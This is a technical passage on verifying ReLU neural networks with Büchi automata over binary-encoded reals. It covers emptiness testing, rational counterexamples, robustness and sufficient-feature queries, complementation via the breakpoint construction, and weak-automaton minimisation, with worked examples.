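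The intersection for a layer adds the exponents of its neurons. Composing the layer with the network so far adds the exponents of both, plus a constant for each equality test. There is one such test per neuron of the previous layer, so one can assign its cost to that neuron's bias and increase c once more to cover it. The final projection again adds no states. After the last layer, each weight and bias has contributed to the exponent once, which gives 2^(c·‖N‖) states in total. ∎

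The constant c does not grow with network depth, because each layer's contribution to the number of states depends only on its own weights. The proof also relies on leaving the automata nondeterministic, because making an automaton deterministic can take exponentially many states, and doing so after every layer would break the argument. Some exponential growth is still unavoidable with this encoding, since even a single weight n/d needs n + d + 1 states after the point.

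### ReLU(3x − 1) step by step

For the neuron y = ReLU(3x − 1), the hidden value is z = 3x − 1. In sign and magnitude, the signs of x and z determine which equation the automaton has to check. In the following table, X and Z are the absolute values of x and z:

| Sign of x | Sign of z | Equation | Output | Condition after deleting z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 3X − Z = 1 | y = z | y = 3x − 1 and y ≥ 0 |
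| + | − | 3X + Z = 1 | y = 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ ⅓ and y = 0 |
| − | − | Z − 3X = 1 | y = 0 | x ≤ 0 and y = 0 |
| − | + | −3X − Z = 1 | none | impossible |

Each of the first three equations has five live remainders. In the first row, the automaton also compares y with z, which takes three states after the point, so there are up to 15 combinations. Five are enough, since an automaton could check 3x − y = 1 directly.

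The effect of the projection is easiest to see in the second row, where the track of y contains only 0s. With e as the running difference, a column with the digits x and z changes e to 2e + 3x + z. Deleting z leaves these transitions after the point:

| e | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | – | −4 |
| −3 | – | −3 or −2 |
| −2 | −4 or −3 | −1 or 0 |
| −1 | −2 or −1 | – |
| 0 | 0 | – |

If x has no integer digits, the fraction part starts in state −1. Now compare two inputs:

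- x = •01010000… is 10/32, so z = −2/32 and y = 0.
- x = •01011000… is 11/32, so z = 1/32 and y = 1/32.

For both, the possible states after four digits are −1 and 0. If the fifth digit is 0, runs can continue forever, for example by staying in state 0. If it is 1, neither state has a transition, so the automaton rejects y = 0 for this input.

This example also shows where the nondeterminism comes from. The input determines z, but the first letter of z is its sign, which may depend on a digit of x arbitrarily far to the right. Each run must therefore fix a sign at the start, and later digits eliminate the runs with the wrong sign.

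The second row's automaton has three states after the point once it is made deterministic and minimised. The binary expansion of ⅓ is •010101…, and two of the states are for inputs whose digits have matched it so far, one for when its next digit is 0 and one for when it is 1. The third state is for inputs that are already smaller than ⅓.

There can also be more than one accepting run. For x = ⅔ and y = 1, the hidden value z is 1, which has two infinite expansions, and each gives an accepting run. Both runs lead to the same output.

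### The maximum network

The network for max(x₁, x₂) has three neurons in its first layer. The first, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), needs a hidden track for x₁ − x₂, and the equation for this difference has four live remainders. The second, h₂ = ReLU(x₂), uses the ReLU automaton unchanged. The third, h₃ = ReLU(−x₂), uses the same automaton with the two signs of x₂ swapped. Intersecting the three automata gives one for the first layer, with tracks for x₁, x₂, h₁, h₂ and h₃.

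The output neuron computes y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ without a ReLU. Its equation, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − y = 0, has five live remainders, from −2 to 2. With saturated automata, both layers can share the tracks of h₁, h₂ and h₃. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −3, the network automaton accepts this word:

```
x₁:   +  0 1 1  •  0 0 0 …
x₂:   −  0 1 1  •  0 0 0 …
h₁:   +  1 1 0  •  0 0 0 …
h₂:   +  0 0 0  •  0 0 0 …
h₃:   +  0 1 1  •  0 0 0 …
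y:    +  0 1 1  •  0 0 0 …
```

The hidden values are 6, 0 and 3, and the output is 6 + 0 − 3 = 3. In the output neuron's automaton, the running difference is 1 after the first digit column, 1 after the second and 0 after the third, and it stays at 0 after the point.

Deleting the tracks of h₁, h₂ and h₃ reduces the number of digit columns from 64 to 8 and leaves

```
x₁:   +  0 1 1  •  0 0 0 …
x₂:   −  0 1 1  •  0 0 0 …
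y:    +  0 1 1  •  0 0 0 …
```

The first digit column now contains only 0s, and the closure adds the same word without it.

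## Testing for emptiness and reading off a counterexample

Once the automaton for the violations is built, we only need to check whether it accepts any word. The digits on the transitions don't matter for this, so an algorithm can treat the automaton as a directed graph. If the labels are symbolic, the algorithm must check that at least one column satisfies a transition's label before following it.

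A Büchi automaton accepts some word exactly when some accepting state is reachable from the initial state and lies on a cycle. If there is such a state, a run can reach it and then follow the cycle forever. Conversely, an accepting run visits accepting states infinitely often, and because there are only finitely many, it visits one of them twice. The part of the run between these two visits is the cycle. Esparza and Blondin (2023), in *Automata Theory*, call the path to the accepting state and the cycle together an *accepting lasso*.

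### Finding a cycle in linear time

Searching for a path from one accepting state back to itself takes time linear in the number of states n and transitions m. But there can be up to n accepting states, so searching from each separately could take on the order of n·(n + m) steps. *Nested depth-first search* avoids this. An outer depth-first search explores the graph from the initial state. Whenever it is about to backtrack from an accepting state q, an inner search looks for a path from q back to q. No inner search enters a state that an earlier inner search has visited, so the algorithm explores each state at most twice.

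Skipping these states is safe. Suppose the inner search from q found no cycle, and a later inner search from r reaches a state s that the search from q visited. If s led to r, then q would lead to r too. But unless q lies on a cycle, the outer search finishes every state that q leads to before it finishes q. Since it finished r after q, s cannot lead to r.

Weak automata don't need the inner searches, as Gaiser and Schwoon explain in *Comparison of Algorithms for Checking Emptiness on Büchi Automata* (2009). The states on any cycle of a weak automaton are either all accepting or all non-accepting. A depth-first search detects a cycle when it finds a transition back to a state on its current path, and the search can stop if that state is accepting. The network automata of Sälzer and colleagues are even simpler, because a path that reaches an accepting state never returns to a non-accepting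 one.

Bollig's bound for the emptiness test counts transitions as well as states. Sälzer and colleagues describe the test as linear in the number of states alone, but Bollig's bound is safer because the search may have to follow up to n² connections among n states.

The search can also start before the automaton is complete. Each state of an intersection is a pair, and the algorithm can compute a pair's successors when the search reaches it. Esparza and Blondin call this working *on the fly*. If the property fails, the search may find a lasso after building only a small part of the intersection, but if the property holds, it must build every reachable pair. Gaiser and Schwoon compared several on-the-fly algorithms on a large set of program-verification benchmarks and found that the running time depended almost entirely on how often they computed a state's successors. The single search for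 weak automata computes each state's successors only once.

### Why some counterexample is always rational

A run along a lasso reads a finite word and then repeats another finite word forever. Every nonempty Büchi automaton therefore accepts at least one *eventually periodic* word, even if it also accepts uncountably many others. When the words encode numbers, the repeated part comes after the radix point, because every accepted word has a finite integer part.

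Each track of such a word encodes a rational number. Let p be the number of fraction digits before the cycle and q the number of digits in the cycle. On a given track, let U be the integer that the digits before the cycle spell if one ignores the point, and let V be the integer that the digits in the cycle spell. The value of the track is then

±(U + V/(2^q − 1)) / 2^p

because a repeating block contributes V/2^q + V/2^(2q) + … = V/(2^q − 1). For example, +1•0010101… has one fraction digit before the repeating block 01, so U = 2, V = 1 and the value is (2 + ⅓)/2 = 7/6. The converse is also true: Milchior (2016), in *Büchi automata recognizing sets of reals definable in first-order logic*, recalls that the rationals are exactly the numbers with eventually periodic encodings.

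If a formula of linear arithmetic describes the violations of a property, any ReLU network that violates the property does so at some rational input, where its hidden values and outputs are also rational. This would not always hold if the formula could multiply variables, since x·x = 2 has only irrational solutions.

One can check a rational counterexample without trusting the verifier by running the network on it with exact fractions. The numbers p and q are the same for all tracks, and a shortest lasso in an automaton with n states has at most n transitions, so all the values have a common denominator below 2ⁿ. Fractions are also more compact than digits. The binary expansion of 1/101, for instance, repeats only after 100 digits.

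Reading off a counterexample requires an automaton that keeps the input tracks. Bollig decides a sentence by projecting out all of its variables, which leaves an automaton over a one-letter alphabet. The cycles of this automaton still determine whether the sentence is true, but they no longer encode any numbers.

### A query whose only answer is 2/3

Suppose we want to know whether some input x satisfies ReLU(3x − 1) = 1. Solving by hand gives x = ⅔, so we can check what the automaton does. It is the intersection of the automata for y = ReLU(3x − 1) and y = 1. The output is positive, so x and y must satisfy 3x − y = 1, and the states are the running differences for z = 3x − 1, with y in place of z. L is the difference before the point, and e is the difference after it.

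If y is written as 1•000…, the search finds this lasso, where each column shows the symbol for x and then the symbol for y:

| State | Column | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | ++ | L = 0 |
| L = 0 | 01 | L = −1 |
| L = −1 | •• | e = −2 |
| e = −2 | 10 | e = −1 |
| e = −1 | 00 | e = −2 |

This is the accepting run from the example for z = 3x − 1, but here the search finds it without being given x. The last two rows form a cycle of accepting states. The cycle has the digits 10 on the track of x, so U = 0, V = 2 and q = 2, which gives x = 2/(2² − 1) = ⅔.

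The search may reach dead ends first. From L = 0, the column 11 leads to L = 2 and then, after the point, to e = 1. There the only possible column has a 1 on the track of y, but y has only 0s left. If y is 0•111… instead, the only cycle alternates between e = −1 and e = 0, and the track of x again repeats 10. No other cycles are reachable after the point, so ⅔ is the only solution.

A search restricted to finite binary strings would find no counterexample. A number with p fraction digits has the form k/2^p, which cannot equal ⅔ because that would require 3k = 2^(p+1), and 3 does not divide any power of 2. With eight fraction digits, the closest input is 171/256, where the output is 257/256. In general, the closest output to 1 from an input with p fraction digits differs from 1 by exactly 1/2^p.

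Infinite expansions matter most for exact equalities and ties. If an input in the interior of the permitted region violates a property by some margin, all sufficiently close inputs violate it too, because the network is continuous. Some of these inputs have finite binary expansions.

Sälzer and colleagues suggest using finite words as a faster but less precise approximation. The automata would accept if they could read the point next, so they would never read fraction digits. In the example, such an automaton accepts the integer parts x = 0 and y = 1, because suitable fraction digits could still complete them to a solution. But x = 0 and y = 1 are not themselves a solution, since the network outputs 0 on the input 0. If the shortened automaton accepts nothing, the full one accepts nothing either. The approximation can therefore prove properties, but it may also report counterexamples that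 don't exist.

### Output reachability

Sälzer and colleagues reduce three tasks to testing an automaton for emptiness. In each case the automaton has size 2^O(‖N‖ + ‖P‖), where ‖N‖ is the size of the network and ‖P‖ is the total size of the numbers in the property. The bound requires every number in the network and the property, even 0 or 1, to have a positive size.

An output reachability property P consists of two conjunctions of linear inequalities with rational coefficients, φ_in for the inputs and φ_out for the outputs. The network satisfies P if

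∃x. (φ_in(x) ∧ φ_out(N(x)))

The automaton for this is the intersection of the network automaton with one automaton for each inequality. For example, the query about ReLU(3x − 1) has no condition on x and has the output conditions y ≤ 1 and −y ≤ −1. Strict inequalities and disjunctions would be no harder to handle, since there are automata for < and for unions.

Theorem 3 of Sälzer and colleagues states that the language of this automaton is empty exactly when the network satisfies P. By their definition, "empty" should be "nonempty", and their proof shows that the accepted words encode the inputs that satisfy φ_in and whose outputs satisfy φ_out. The slip may come from the theorems for the other two tasks, where P is a desirable property and the automaton detects violations, so "empty" is correct.

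The definition follows common usage. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), a query consists of an input region and an output region, usually of undesired outputs. The answer is SAT if the network maps some input in the input region to an output in the output region, and UNSAT otherwise. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) calls a network safe exactly when the query for a counterexample is UNSAT. A nonempty automaton corresponds to SAT.

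### Local robustness

For local robustness, class h must win at every input within Manhattan distance d of r. The automaton for violations is the intersection of three automata:

- the network automaton;
- a distance automaton, which accepts x if |x₁ − r₁| + … + |xₘ − rₘ| ≤ d;
- an automaton for "class h does not win", which is the union of the automata for yₕ ≤ yⱼ over all other classes j.

The property holds exactly when the intersection is empty.

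To build the distance automaton, Sälzer and colleagues temporarily add four tracks per input, for −xᵢ, rᵢ, rᵢ − xᵢ and |rᵢ − xᵢ|, and two more for the sum and d. A 28 × 28 pixel image therefore needs 3,138 extra tracks. The upper bounds uᵢ in the specification catalogue's robustness formula would need only 784, one per pixel.

The third automaton must use ≤ instead of <, because class h has to win outright and a tie is already a violation. Take a network with one input and the two scores

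y₁ = ReLU(3x − 1) and y₂ = 1

Class 1 has the higher score exactly when x > ⅔. At r = 1, the property for class 1 holds for d = 0.33 because all permitted inputs are at least 0.67. For d = ⅓, the smallest permitted input is ⅔, where both scores are 1. This input is the only counterexample, and an automaton that used < would miss it.

### Sufficient features

For an input r, a set I of features is *sufficient* if fixing those features to their values in r determines the output:

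∀x. (xᵢ = rᵢ for all i in I ⇒ N(x) = N(r))

Such a set can serve as an explanation of the output, because changes to the other features do not affect the output. Sälzer and colleagues let x range over rational vectors only, but their automaton reads real ones. The two versions are equivalent, because if there is any counterexample, there is a rational one.

The automaton runs two copies of the network in parallel, one on x and one on x′. Further automata fix x′ to r, require xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i in I, and require the two outputs to differ. The set I is sufficient exactly when the language of the resulting automaton is empty. Since r is fixed, one can instead compute N(r) in advance and compare the output for x with it, which makes the second copy unnecessary.

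For the maximum network and r = (3, −3), the output is 3. The set containing only the first feature is not sufficient, because (3, 4) has the output 4. If both features must lie between −3 and 3, the set is sufficient, because the second feature can no longer exceed 3. For images, the query should therefore include the permitted range of each pixel. Otherwise, the explanation must also hold for pixel values that cannot occur.

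Usually one wants to find a small sufficient set rather than test a given one. Sälzer and colleagues note that trying every set of l features out of m takes up to "m choose l" emptiness tests, and they leave open whether one can do better. For ten of 784 pixels, that is about 2.3 · 10²² tests. If one only wants a set from which no feature can be dropped, 784 tests are enough. One starts with all the features and goes through them in turn, dropping each one if those left are still sufficient. This works because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. The result may not be the smallest sufficient set.

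### Why these tests need no complementation

Each of the three automata accepts numbers that satisfy certain conditions, and none of these conditions negates a network atom. The conditions that sound negative can be written as comparisons. "yₕ is not greater than yⱼ" means yₕ ≤ yⱼ, and "y and y′ differ" means y < y′ or y′ < y. Union, intersection and projection are therefore enough to build the automata. Sälzer and colleagues point out that their tasks need only the part of linear arithmetic with existential quantifiers and no negation, and they see this as a reason to build automata directly from networks.

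Complementing the automaton for equality could not have produced the one for "differ" within the class of nondeterministic weak automata, because this class is not closed under complementation. For example, a nondeterministic weak automaton can recognize the set of words with finitely many 1s, but none can recognize its complement. Properties with alternating quantifiers, such as surjectivity, do require complementation.

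### Using the automaton again

An emptiness test gives one answer and at most one counterexample, but one can intersect the same network automaton with other specifications without translating the network again, because the automaton represents the whole input-output relation. This requires building the full automaton, which involves some of the work that an on-the-fly search would avoid.

We can also project out everything except the inputs to get an automaton for all violating inputs, not just one counterexample. In the robustness example with d = ½, these inputs form the interval from ½ to ⅔. If we fix the output instead, we get an automaton for all inputs that produce it.

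Milchior shows how to turn a minimal weak deterministic automaton for a set of non-negative real numbers back into an existential formula of linear arithmetic. The conversion takes time that grows slightly faster than the square of the automaton's size. Listing the set's intervals can take much longer, because their number is not bounded by any polynomial in the number of states.

Besides the equivalence test on minimal automata, Boigelot and colleagues mention a test for whether the set represented by one automaton includes the set represented by another. Intersecting the automata of two networks gives the input-output pairs that the networks share. For example, ReLU(3x − 1) and a network that always outputs 1 share only the pair (⅔, 1).

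Sälzer and colleagues also propose the symmetric difference, the set of pairs that belong to exactly one of the two networks, but they expect that this will generally require a Büchi automaton outside their restricted class. It doesn't, thanks to Bollig's translation of negated network atoms. With it, a pair (x, y) belongs to N₁ but not to N₂ exactly when

N₁(x) = y ∧ ∃y′. (N₂(x) = y′ ∧ y ≠ y′)

This formula again needs only intersection, union and projection. Combining it with the version that swaps N₁ and N₂ gives the symmetric difference, which is empty exactly when the two networks compute the same function. Sälzer and colleagues suggest looking for problems where such a finite representation makes automata better than other techniques.

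## Negation and alternating quantifiers: complementing the automaton

A network N is surjective if the sentence ∀y. ∃x. N(x) = y is true. Automata have an operation for "there exists", namely projection, but none for "for all". One therefore rewrites the sentence with two negations,

¬∃y. ¬∃x. N(x) = y

and works from the inside out: delete the tracks of x, complement, delete the tracks of y, complement again.

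Bollig rewrites every sentence as a prefix of ∃ and ¬∃ followed by a quantifier-free formula. Each ∃ requires a projection and the closure step that restores short encodings. Each ¬∃ requires the same two steps, then complementation and intersection with the automaton for well-formed words. Negations inside the quantifier-free formula are easy because ¬(s ≤ t) is t < s. The outermost negation is also easy because no tracks are left by then and only one word is possible, so one can test the automaton for emptiness and reverse the answer.

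Surjectivity thus needs one real complementation, but it comes directly after a projection, which has usually made the automaton nondeterministic.

### Why swapping accepting states fails

In a deterministic weak automaton with a transition for every letter, each word has one run, which eventually stays in either an accepting or a non-accepting component. Swapping the two kinds of component gives the complement. This swap can fail for nondeterministic automata, even for very simple arithmetic.

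The worked example of the neuron ReLU(3x − 1) expresses x ≤ ⅓ as ∃z. (3x + z = 1) for non-negative x and z. Once we remove the track of z, the states after the point are the running differences e from −4 to 0, with the transitions from that example, and all five are accepting. On the input x = •000…, which starts in state −1, one run stays at −1 forever, so the automaton correctly accepts. Another run goes from −1 to −2 to −4 and gets stuck because it uses the wrong digits for z. If we add a dead state for stuck runs and then swap accepting and non-accepting states, this second run becomes accepting. The resulting automaton therefore accepts x = 0, although the complement should accept only x > ⅓.

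For finite words, the standard remedy is the *subset construction*, which makes the automaton deterministic. Each state of the new automaton is the set of original states that some run could have reached after the letters read so far. On infinite words, these sets can contain too little information to determine acceptance. *Constructions and Algorithms for ω-Automata* (Löding, 2013) shows this with two words that produce the same sequence of sets, although the original automaton accepts only one of them.

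A slight variation on the automaton for "finitely many 1s" has this problem. It starts in p, where on either digit it can stay or move to q. In q, the only accepting state, it can read only 0s, and it stays there. The set of reachable states is {p, q} after every digit of every word. On 000… a single run can stay in q forever. On 111… some run is also in q after every digit, but it dies at the next digit and a new one replaces it. The sets don't record whether the run in q is the same one as before.

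### Complementing arbitrary Büchi automata

Büchi solved the problem in 1962 by storing much more. As Löding explains, the construction gives each finite word a *profile*, which records for every pair of states whether the word leads from one to the other, and whether it can do so through an accepting state. Each pair has three possibilities, so an automaton with n states has at most 3^(n²) profiles. By Ramsey's theorem, one can cut every infinite word into a first block followed by infinitely many blocks that all have the same profile. The profile of the first block and the repeated profile together determine whether the automaton accepts the word. A complement automaton can guess both profiles and check them, using at most 3^(n²) · 3^(n²) states, or about 2.7 · 10⁹⁵ for n = 10.

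In 1988 Safra found a complementation construction with 2^O(n log n) states, and the same year Michel proved that some n-state automata need at least n! states for their complement. Since n! is itself 2^Θ(n log n), no construction can improve on Safra's by more than a constant factor in the exponent. In 2006 Yan raised the lower bound to about (0.76n)ⁿ, which is about 640 million for ten states. *Büchi complementation made tight* (2009) gives a construction that exceeds this bound by a factor of O(n²).

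The best constructions of this kind replace the set of reachable states with a ranking. According to *Unifying Büchi Complementation Constructions* (2013), most states of the complement automaton consist of a *level ranking* and an *obligation set*. Roughly, the ranking gives each reachable state a number that never rises along a run, and the obligation set contains the states whose number still has to fall.

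One can also make the automaton deterministic first. Löding cites a 2010 comparison in which this approach did best, but it is unpleasant to program. Boker and Kupferman write in *Translating to Co-Büchi Made Tight, Unified, and Useful* that industry has only partially accepted methods that depend on determinisation. They blame the intricate constructions and an "awfully complex" state space that does not lend itself to optimisation or symbolic implementation. The deterministic automaton also needs a more complicated acceptance condition than Büchi's.

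Shrinking the automaton after each step would make this less of a problem, but Schewe proved in 2010 that finding the smallest deterministic Büchi automaton for a language is NP-complete. For a formula with several quantifier alternations, the automaton would therefore remain large and unminimised from one complementation to the next.

### The shape of definable sets

Boigelot and colleagues avoid this by showing that arithmetic never needs general Büchi automata. Their argument starts from the sets of numbers themselves.

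A set of points is *open* if every point in it has a ball around it that lies in the set, and *closed* if its complement is open. On the real line, x < 1 defines an open set and x ≤ 1 a closed one. The interval [0, 1) is neither, but it is both a countable union of closed sets, the intervals [0, 1 − 1/n] for n ≥ 1, and a countable intersection of open sets, the intervals (−1/n, 1). The class of countable unions of closed sets is called F_σ, and the class of countable intersections of open sets is called G_δ.

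**Theorem.** Every set that a formula of mixed arithmetic defines belongs to both F_σ and G_δ.

Without the integer predicate, this is quick to prove. Symbolic quantifier elimination turns the formula into a finite combination of linear inequalities. Each inequality defines an open or closed set, and finite combinations of such sets belong to both classes.

With integers, Boigelot and colleagues argue as follows:

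1. It is enough to show that every definable set is in F_σ. The complement of a definable set is definable too, and if the complement is a countable union of closed sets, the set itself is a countable intersection of open ones.
2. Split every variable x into an integer part x_I and a fractional part x_F with 0 ≤ x_F < 1. The equation z = x + y then has two cases, depending on whether the fractions produce a carry. Either z_I = x_I + y_I and z_F = x_F + y_F, or z_I = x_I + y_I + 1 and z_F = x_F + y_F − 1.
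3. Each comparison now involves only integer parts or only fractional parts. One can therefore rearrange the formula until every quantifier governs only one kind.
4. Choose values for the integer parts of the free variables. The subformulas about integers then become simply true or false, and what remains is a formula of linear real arithmetic about the fractions, whose solutions form a set in F_σ. There are only countably many choices of integers, and a countable union of F_σ sets is again in F_σ. ∎

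### From sets of numbers to sets of words

The same notions apply to infinite words if two words count as close when they share a long prefix. A set of words is then open if every word in it has a finite prefix that guarantees membership. For example, the set of words that contain a 1 is open, because the prefix ending at the first 1 guarantees membership.

A deterministic Büchi automaton accepts a word if its run visits accepting states at least n times for every n. For each n, a finite prefix is enough to confirm n visits, so the words that meet this condition form an open set. The language is the intersection of these open sets, so it is in G_δ. Deterministic co-Büchi automata accept the complements of such languages, which are in F_σ. In 1969 Landweber proved the converse for all languages that Büchi automata, including nondeterministic ones, can recognise. Every such language in G_δ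 has a deterministic Büchi automaton, and every such language in F_σ has a deterministic co-Büchi automaton. Deterministic weak automata can be treated as either kind, and they accept exactly the recognisable languages that are in both G_δ and F_σ.

Kupferman, Morgenstern and Murano, in *Typeness for ω-Regular Automata*, chart how the kinds of automata relate. Three small languages are enough to tell most of them apart:

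| Automaton | At least one 1 | Infinitely many 1s | Finitely many 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic weak | yes | no | no |
| Deterministic Büchi | yes | yes | no |
| Deterministic co-Büchi | yes | no | yes |
| Nondeterministic weak | yes | no | yes |
| Nondeterministic Büchi | yes | yes | yes |

The rows for deterministic co-Büchi and nondeterministic weak automata agree because these two kinds accept the same languages.

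It remains to show that encoding a set of numbers preserves its class. The encodings of an open set of numbers don't form an open set of words, because invalid words lie arbitrarily close to every valid one. For example, replacing the millionth fraction digit in an encoding of ½ with a second separator gives a word that encodes nothing. Boigelot and colleagues therefore first add to the encodings all words that have a separator but are invalid because of a second separator or an illegal first column. The enlarged set is open, and so is the set of added words. Removing the added words from the enlarged set leaves the intersection of an open set and a closed set, which belongs to both F_σ and G_δ. A similar argument works for closed sets of numbers, and countable unions and intersections then extend the result to every set in F_σ and G_δ.

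Some deterministic weak automaton therefore accepts exactly the encodings of any definable set.

### Inherently weak automata

Boigelot and colleagues show that the determinisation procedure produces a weak automaton, up to a trivial relabelling. The algorithm needs this result as well as the existence proof, because an automaton can accept the right language without being weak.

A cycle is accepting if it contains at least one accepting state. A Büchi automaton is *inherently weak* if no reachable strongly connected component contains both an accepting and a non-accepting cycle. Such an automaton may not be weak, for instance if its only cycle alternates between an accepting and a non-accepting state. But every run that stays in this cycle visits the accepting state infinitely often, so we can mark both states as accepting without changing the language. In general, we mark all states of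 a component as accepting if it contains an accepting cycle, and as non-accepting otherwise.

**Theorem.** If a deterministic Büchi automaton accepts a language in both F_σ and G_δ, it is inherently weak.

*Proof.* Suppose a deterministic automaton A has a reachable component with both an accepting and a non-accepting cycle. Let w₁ be a word that leads to the accepting cycle and then repeats it forever, so A accepts w₁. Let w₂ agree with w₁ for as long as we like, then lead to the non-accepting cycle and repeat it forever. A rejects w₂, because a deterministic automaton has no other run on it. Let w₃ agree with w₂ for as long as we like, then lead back to the accepting cycle and repeat it forever, and so on. A alternately accepts and rejects these words, and each can agree with the one before it on an arbitrarily long prefix.

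Now suppose a deterministic weak automaton B accepts the same language. On w₁, its run settles in an accepting component C₁ after some number of steps. We choose w₂ so that it agrees with w₁ for longer than that. The run on w₂ then also enters C₁, but it must leave again, because B rejects w₂, and it settles in a non-accepting component C₂. We choose w₃ so that its run also reaches C₂ before the two words part, and this run must move on to an accepting component C₃. A run can never return to a component that it has left, so B would need infinitely many components. No such B exists, and the language is therefore not in both classes. ∎

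Kupferman and colleagues have a shorter proof that uses another part of Landweber's work. If a deterministic automaton's language also has a deterministic Büchi automaton, then any strongly connected set of states that contains an accepting cycle is accepting. By symmetry, if the language has a deterministic co-Büchi automaton, any such set that contains a rejecting cycle is rejecting. If the language has both, a component with both kinds of cycle would have to be both accepting and rejecting, which is impossible. The proof also covers deterministic co-Büchi automata, which is useful because the determinisation procedure produces one.

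### The breakpoint construction

A weak automaton is also a co-Büchi automaton, so the *breakpoint construction* (Miyano and Hayashi, 1984) can make it deterministic. This construction extends the subset construction with a second set, which holds the states reached by runs that have avoided rejecting states since the set was last reset.

Each state of the new automaton is a pair (S, R) of sets of old states. S contains all the states that some run could have reached, as before. R contains those that a run could have reached while staying in accepting states ever since the last *breakpoint*, which is a moment when R is empty. The new automaton starts with the old initial state in S and with R empty. When it reads a letter, it updates the pair like this:

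- The new S contains all successors of states in S.
- If R was not empty, the new R contains the accepting successors of states in R.
- If R was empty, the new R contains all the accepting states in the new S.

It accepts a word if there are only finitely many breakpoints.

To see why this is correct, suppose the old automaton accepts a word. One of its runs eventually stays in accepting states. If there is a breakpoint after that, the next letter puts this run's state into R, and R contains the run's current state from then on, so no further breakpoint occurs. Conversely, suppose breakpoints eventually stop. Then R stays non-empty, so there are arbitrarily long stretches of runs that remain in accepting states. Because each state has only finitely many successors, some infinite run must also eventually remain in accepting states.

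For the automaton with states p and q that defeated the subset construction, the procedure gives three states:

| (S, R) | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ({p}, ∅) | ({p, q}, {q}) | ({p, q}, {q}) |
| ({p, q}, {q}) | ({p, q}, {q}) | ({p, q}, ∅) |
| ({p, q}, ∅) | ({p, q}, {q}) | ({p, q}, {q}) |

On 000…, R is {q} from the first letter on, so there are no more breakpoints and the new automaton accepts. On 111…, a breakpoint occurs at every second letter, so the automaton rejects. The two runs differ only in R, not in S.

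Each old state is either outside S, in S but not in R, or in both. Boker and Kupferman note that the new automaton therefore has at most 3ⁿ states, which is 2^O(n). For n = 10 the bound is 59,049, compared with about 640 million for a general complementation. An implementation only has to tag some of the states in S, so it behaves much like the ordinary subset construction.

### Complementing the result

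A deterministic co-Büchi automaton is easy to complement. It accepts a word if its run visits breakpoints only finitely often, so we keep the states and transitions and require infinitely many visits instead. The result is a deterministic Büchi automaton whose accepting states are the breakpoints.

In general, this works only once. The three-state automaton above becomes a Büchi automaton for "infinitely many 1s", which is not inherently weak because its last two states form a component in which one cycle has a breakpoint and another, the loop on 0, has none. If a formula required another projection, we would have a nondeterministic Büchi automaton that no weak automaton could replace, and complementing it would require one of the general methods.

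For arithmetic, the two theorems rule this out. Deleting a track from an automaton for a definable set gives, after closure, an automaton for another definable set. The breakpoint construction therefore produces an inherently weak automaton, which we can relabel to make it weak, so the next projection starts from the same kind of automaton as the last. The closure has to come before the determinisation because the theorem is about the set of *all* encodings.

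The complementation of x ≤ ⅓, the example with the running difference e, then goes as follows. We only consider words with a plus sign. All states behind the point are accepting, so R is always equal to S there and it is enough to list S:

| S | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| {−1} | {−2, −1} | ∅ |
| {−2, −1} | {−4, …, −1} | {−1, 0} |
| {−1, 0} | {−2, −1, 0} | ∅ |
| {−2, −1, 0} | {−4, …, 0} | {−1, 0} |
| {−4, …, −1} | {−4, …, −1} | {−4, …, 0} |
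| {−4, …, 0} | {−4, …, 0} | {−4, …, 0} |

After reading the point, the automaton is in {−1} if x has no integer digits, and in {−1, 0} if its integer digits are all 0. Once the digits read so far are enough to determine that x is smaller than ⅓, the automaton reaches one of the last two sets, from which it accepts whatever digits follow. If they determine that x is larger, it reaches the empty set and stays there.

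Swapping the components makes the empty set accepting and all the other sets after the point non-accepting, so the new automaton accepts exactly when x > ⅓. It now has only one run on x = •000…, and that run never reaches the empty set.

The states before the point also change from non-accepting to accepting. The complement therefore accepts +0000…, which has no point, and words with two points, which lead to the empty set. Intersecting the complement with the three-state automaton for well-formed words removes all of these words.

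One can even omit R, because Kupferman and colleagues prove that if some deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes the language of a nondeterministic co-Büchi automaton, then so does one with the states and transitions of the plain subset construction. For arithmetic, this reduces the bound from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ. One must still determine which components to mark as accepting. For each component, one can pick a cycle, form a word that leads to the cycle and repeats it, and test whether the original automaton accepts that word. In *Mechanizing the Powerset Construction for Restricted Classes of omega-Automata*, Dax, Eisinger and Klaedtke study how and when the subset construction for finite words is enough in this way.

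### Minimisation

Not all six sets in the last table are necessary. The sets {−1} and {−1, 0} accept the same continuations, as do {−2, −1} and {−2, −1, 0}. The last two sets both accept every continuation. Merging each pair leaves three states and the empty set.

For automata on finite words, Hopcroft's algorithm finds all such mergers in time O(n log n). It begins by separating accepting from non-accepting states, which on infinite words can separate states that could be merged. For example, no transition leads back to {−1}, so a run visits it at most once. We could mark it as non-accepting without changing the language, but Hopcroft's algorithm would then not merge it with {−1, 0}.

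Löding (2001), in *Efficient minimization of deterministic weak ω-automata*, minimizes these automata by first giving each state that lies on no cycle a new accepting status, which depends on the components reachable from it. Hopcroft's algorithm then produces the unique minimal weak automaton. The relabelling takes linear time, so the whole procedure keeps Hopcroft's O(n log n) running time.

This efficiency is specific to weak automata. *Efficient Learning of Weak Deterministic Büchi Automata* (2025) notes that minimisation is NP-hard for the next larger classes, deterministic Büchi and deterministic co-Büchi automata.

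Minimising the automaton after each step can help a lot in practice. Löding gives the example of MONA, a tool that translates formulas about finite sets of natural numbers into automata on finite words. The worst-case complexity for that logic is very high, but MONA can translate long formulas because it minimises the intermediate automata. In one case it analysed Hyman's algorithm, which is meant to stop two processes from using a shared resource at the same time, and found a counterexample of length ten.

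### Numbers with finite binary expansions

The topological theorem also shows that mixed arithmetic cannot express the set of numbers with a finite binary expansion, which have the form k/2^p for integers k and p. Their encodings are the well-formed words that end in only 0s or only 1s. A nondeterministic weak automaton can recognise them by guessing where the constant ending begins, just as the automaton for "finitely many 1s" guesses where the last 1 is.

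No deterministic weak automaton can recognize this language. The word +0•000… is in the language. Replacing its digits from some distant position onwards with 010101… gives a word outside the language, and then replacing the digits from an even more distant position onwards with 000… gives a word in the language again. This is the alternating sequence from the proof above, so the language cannot belong to both F_σ and G_δ, and no formula of mixed arithmetic defines the set.

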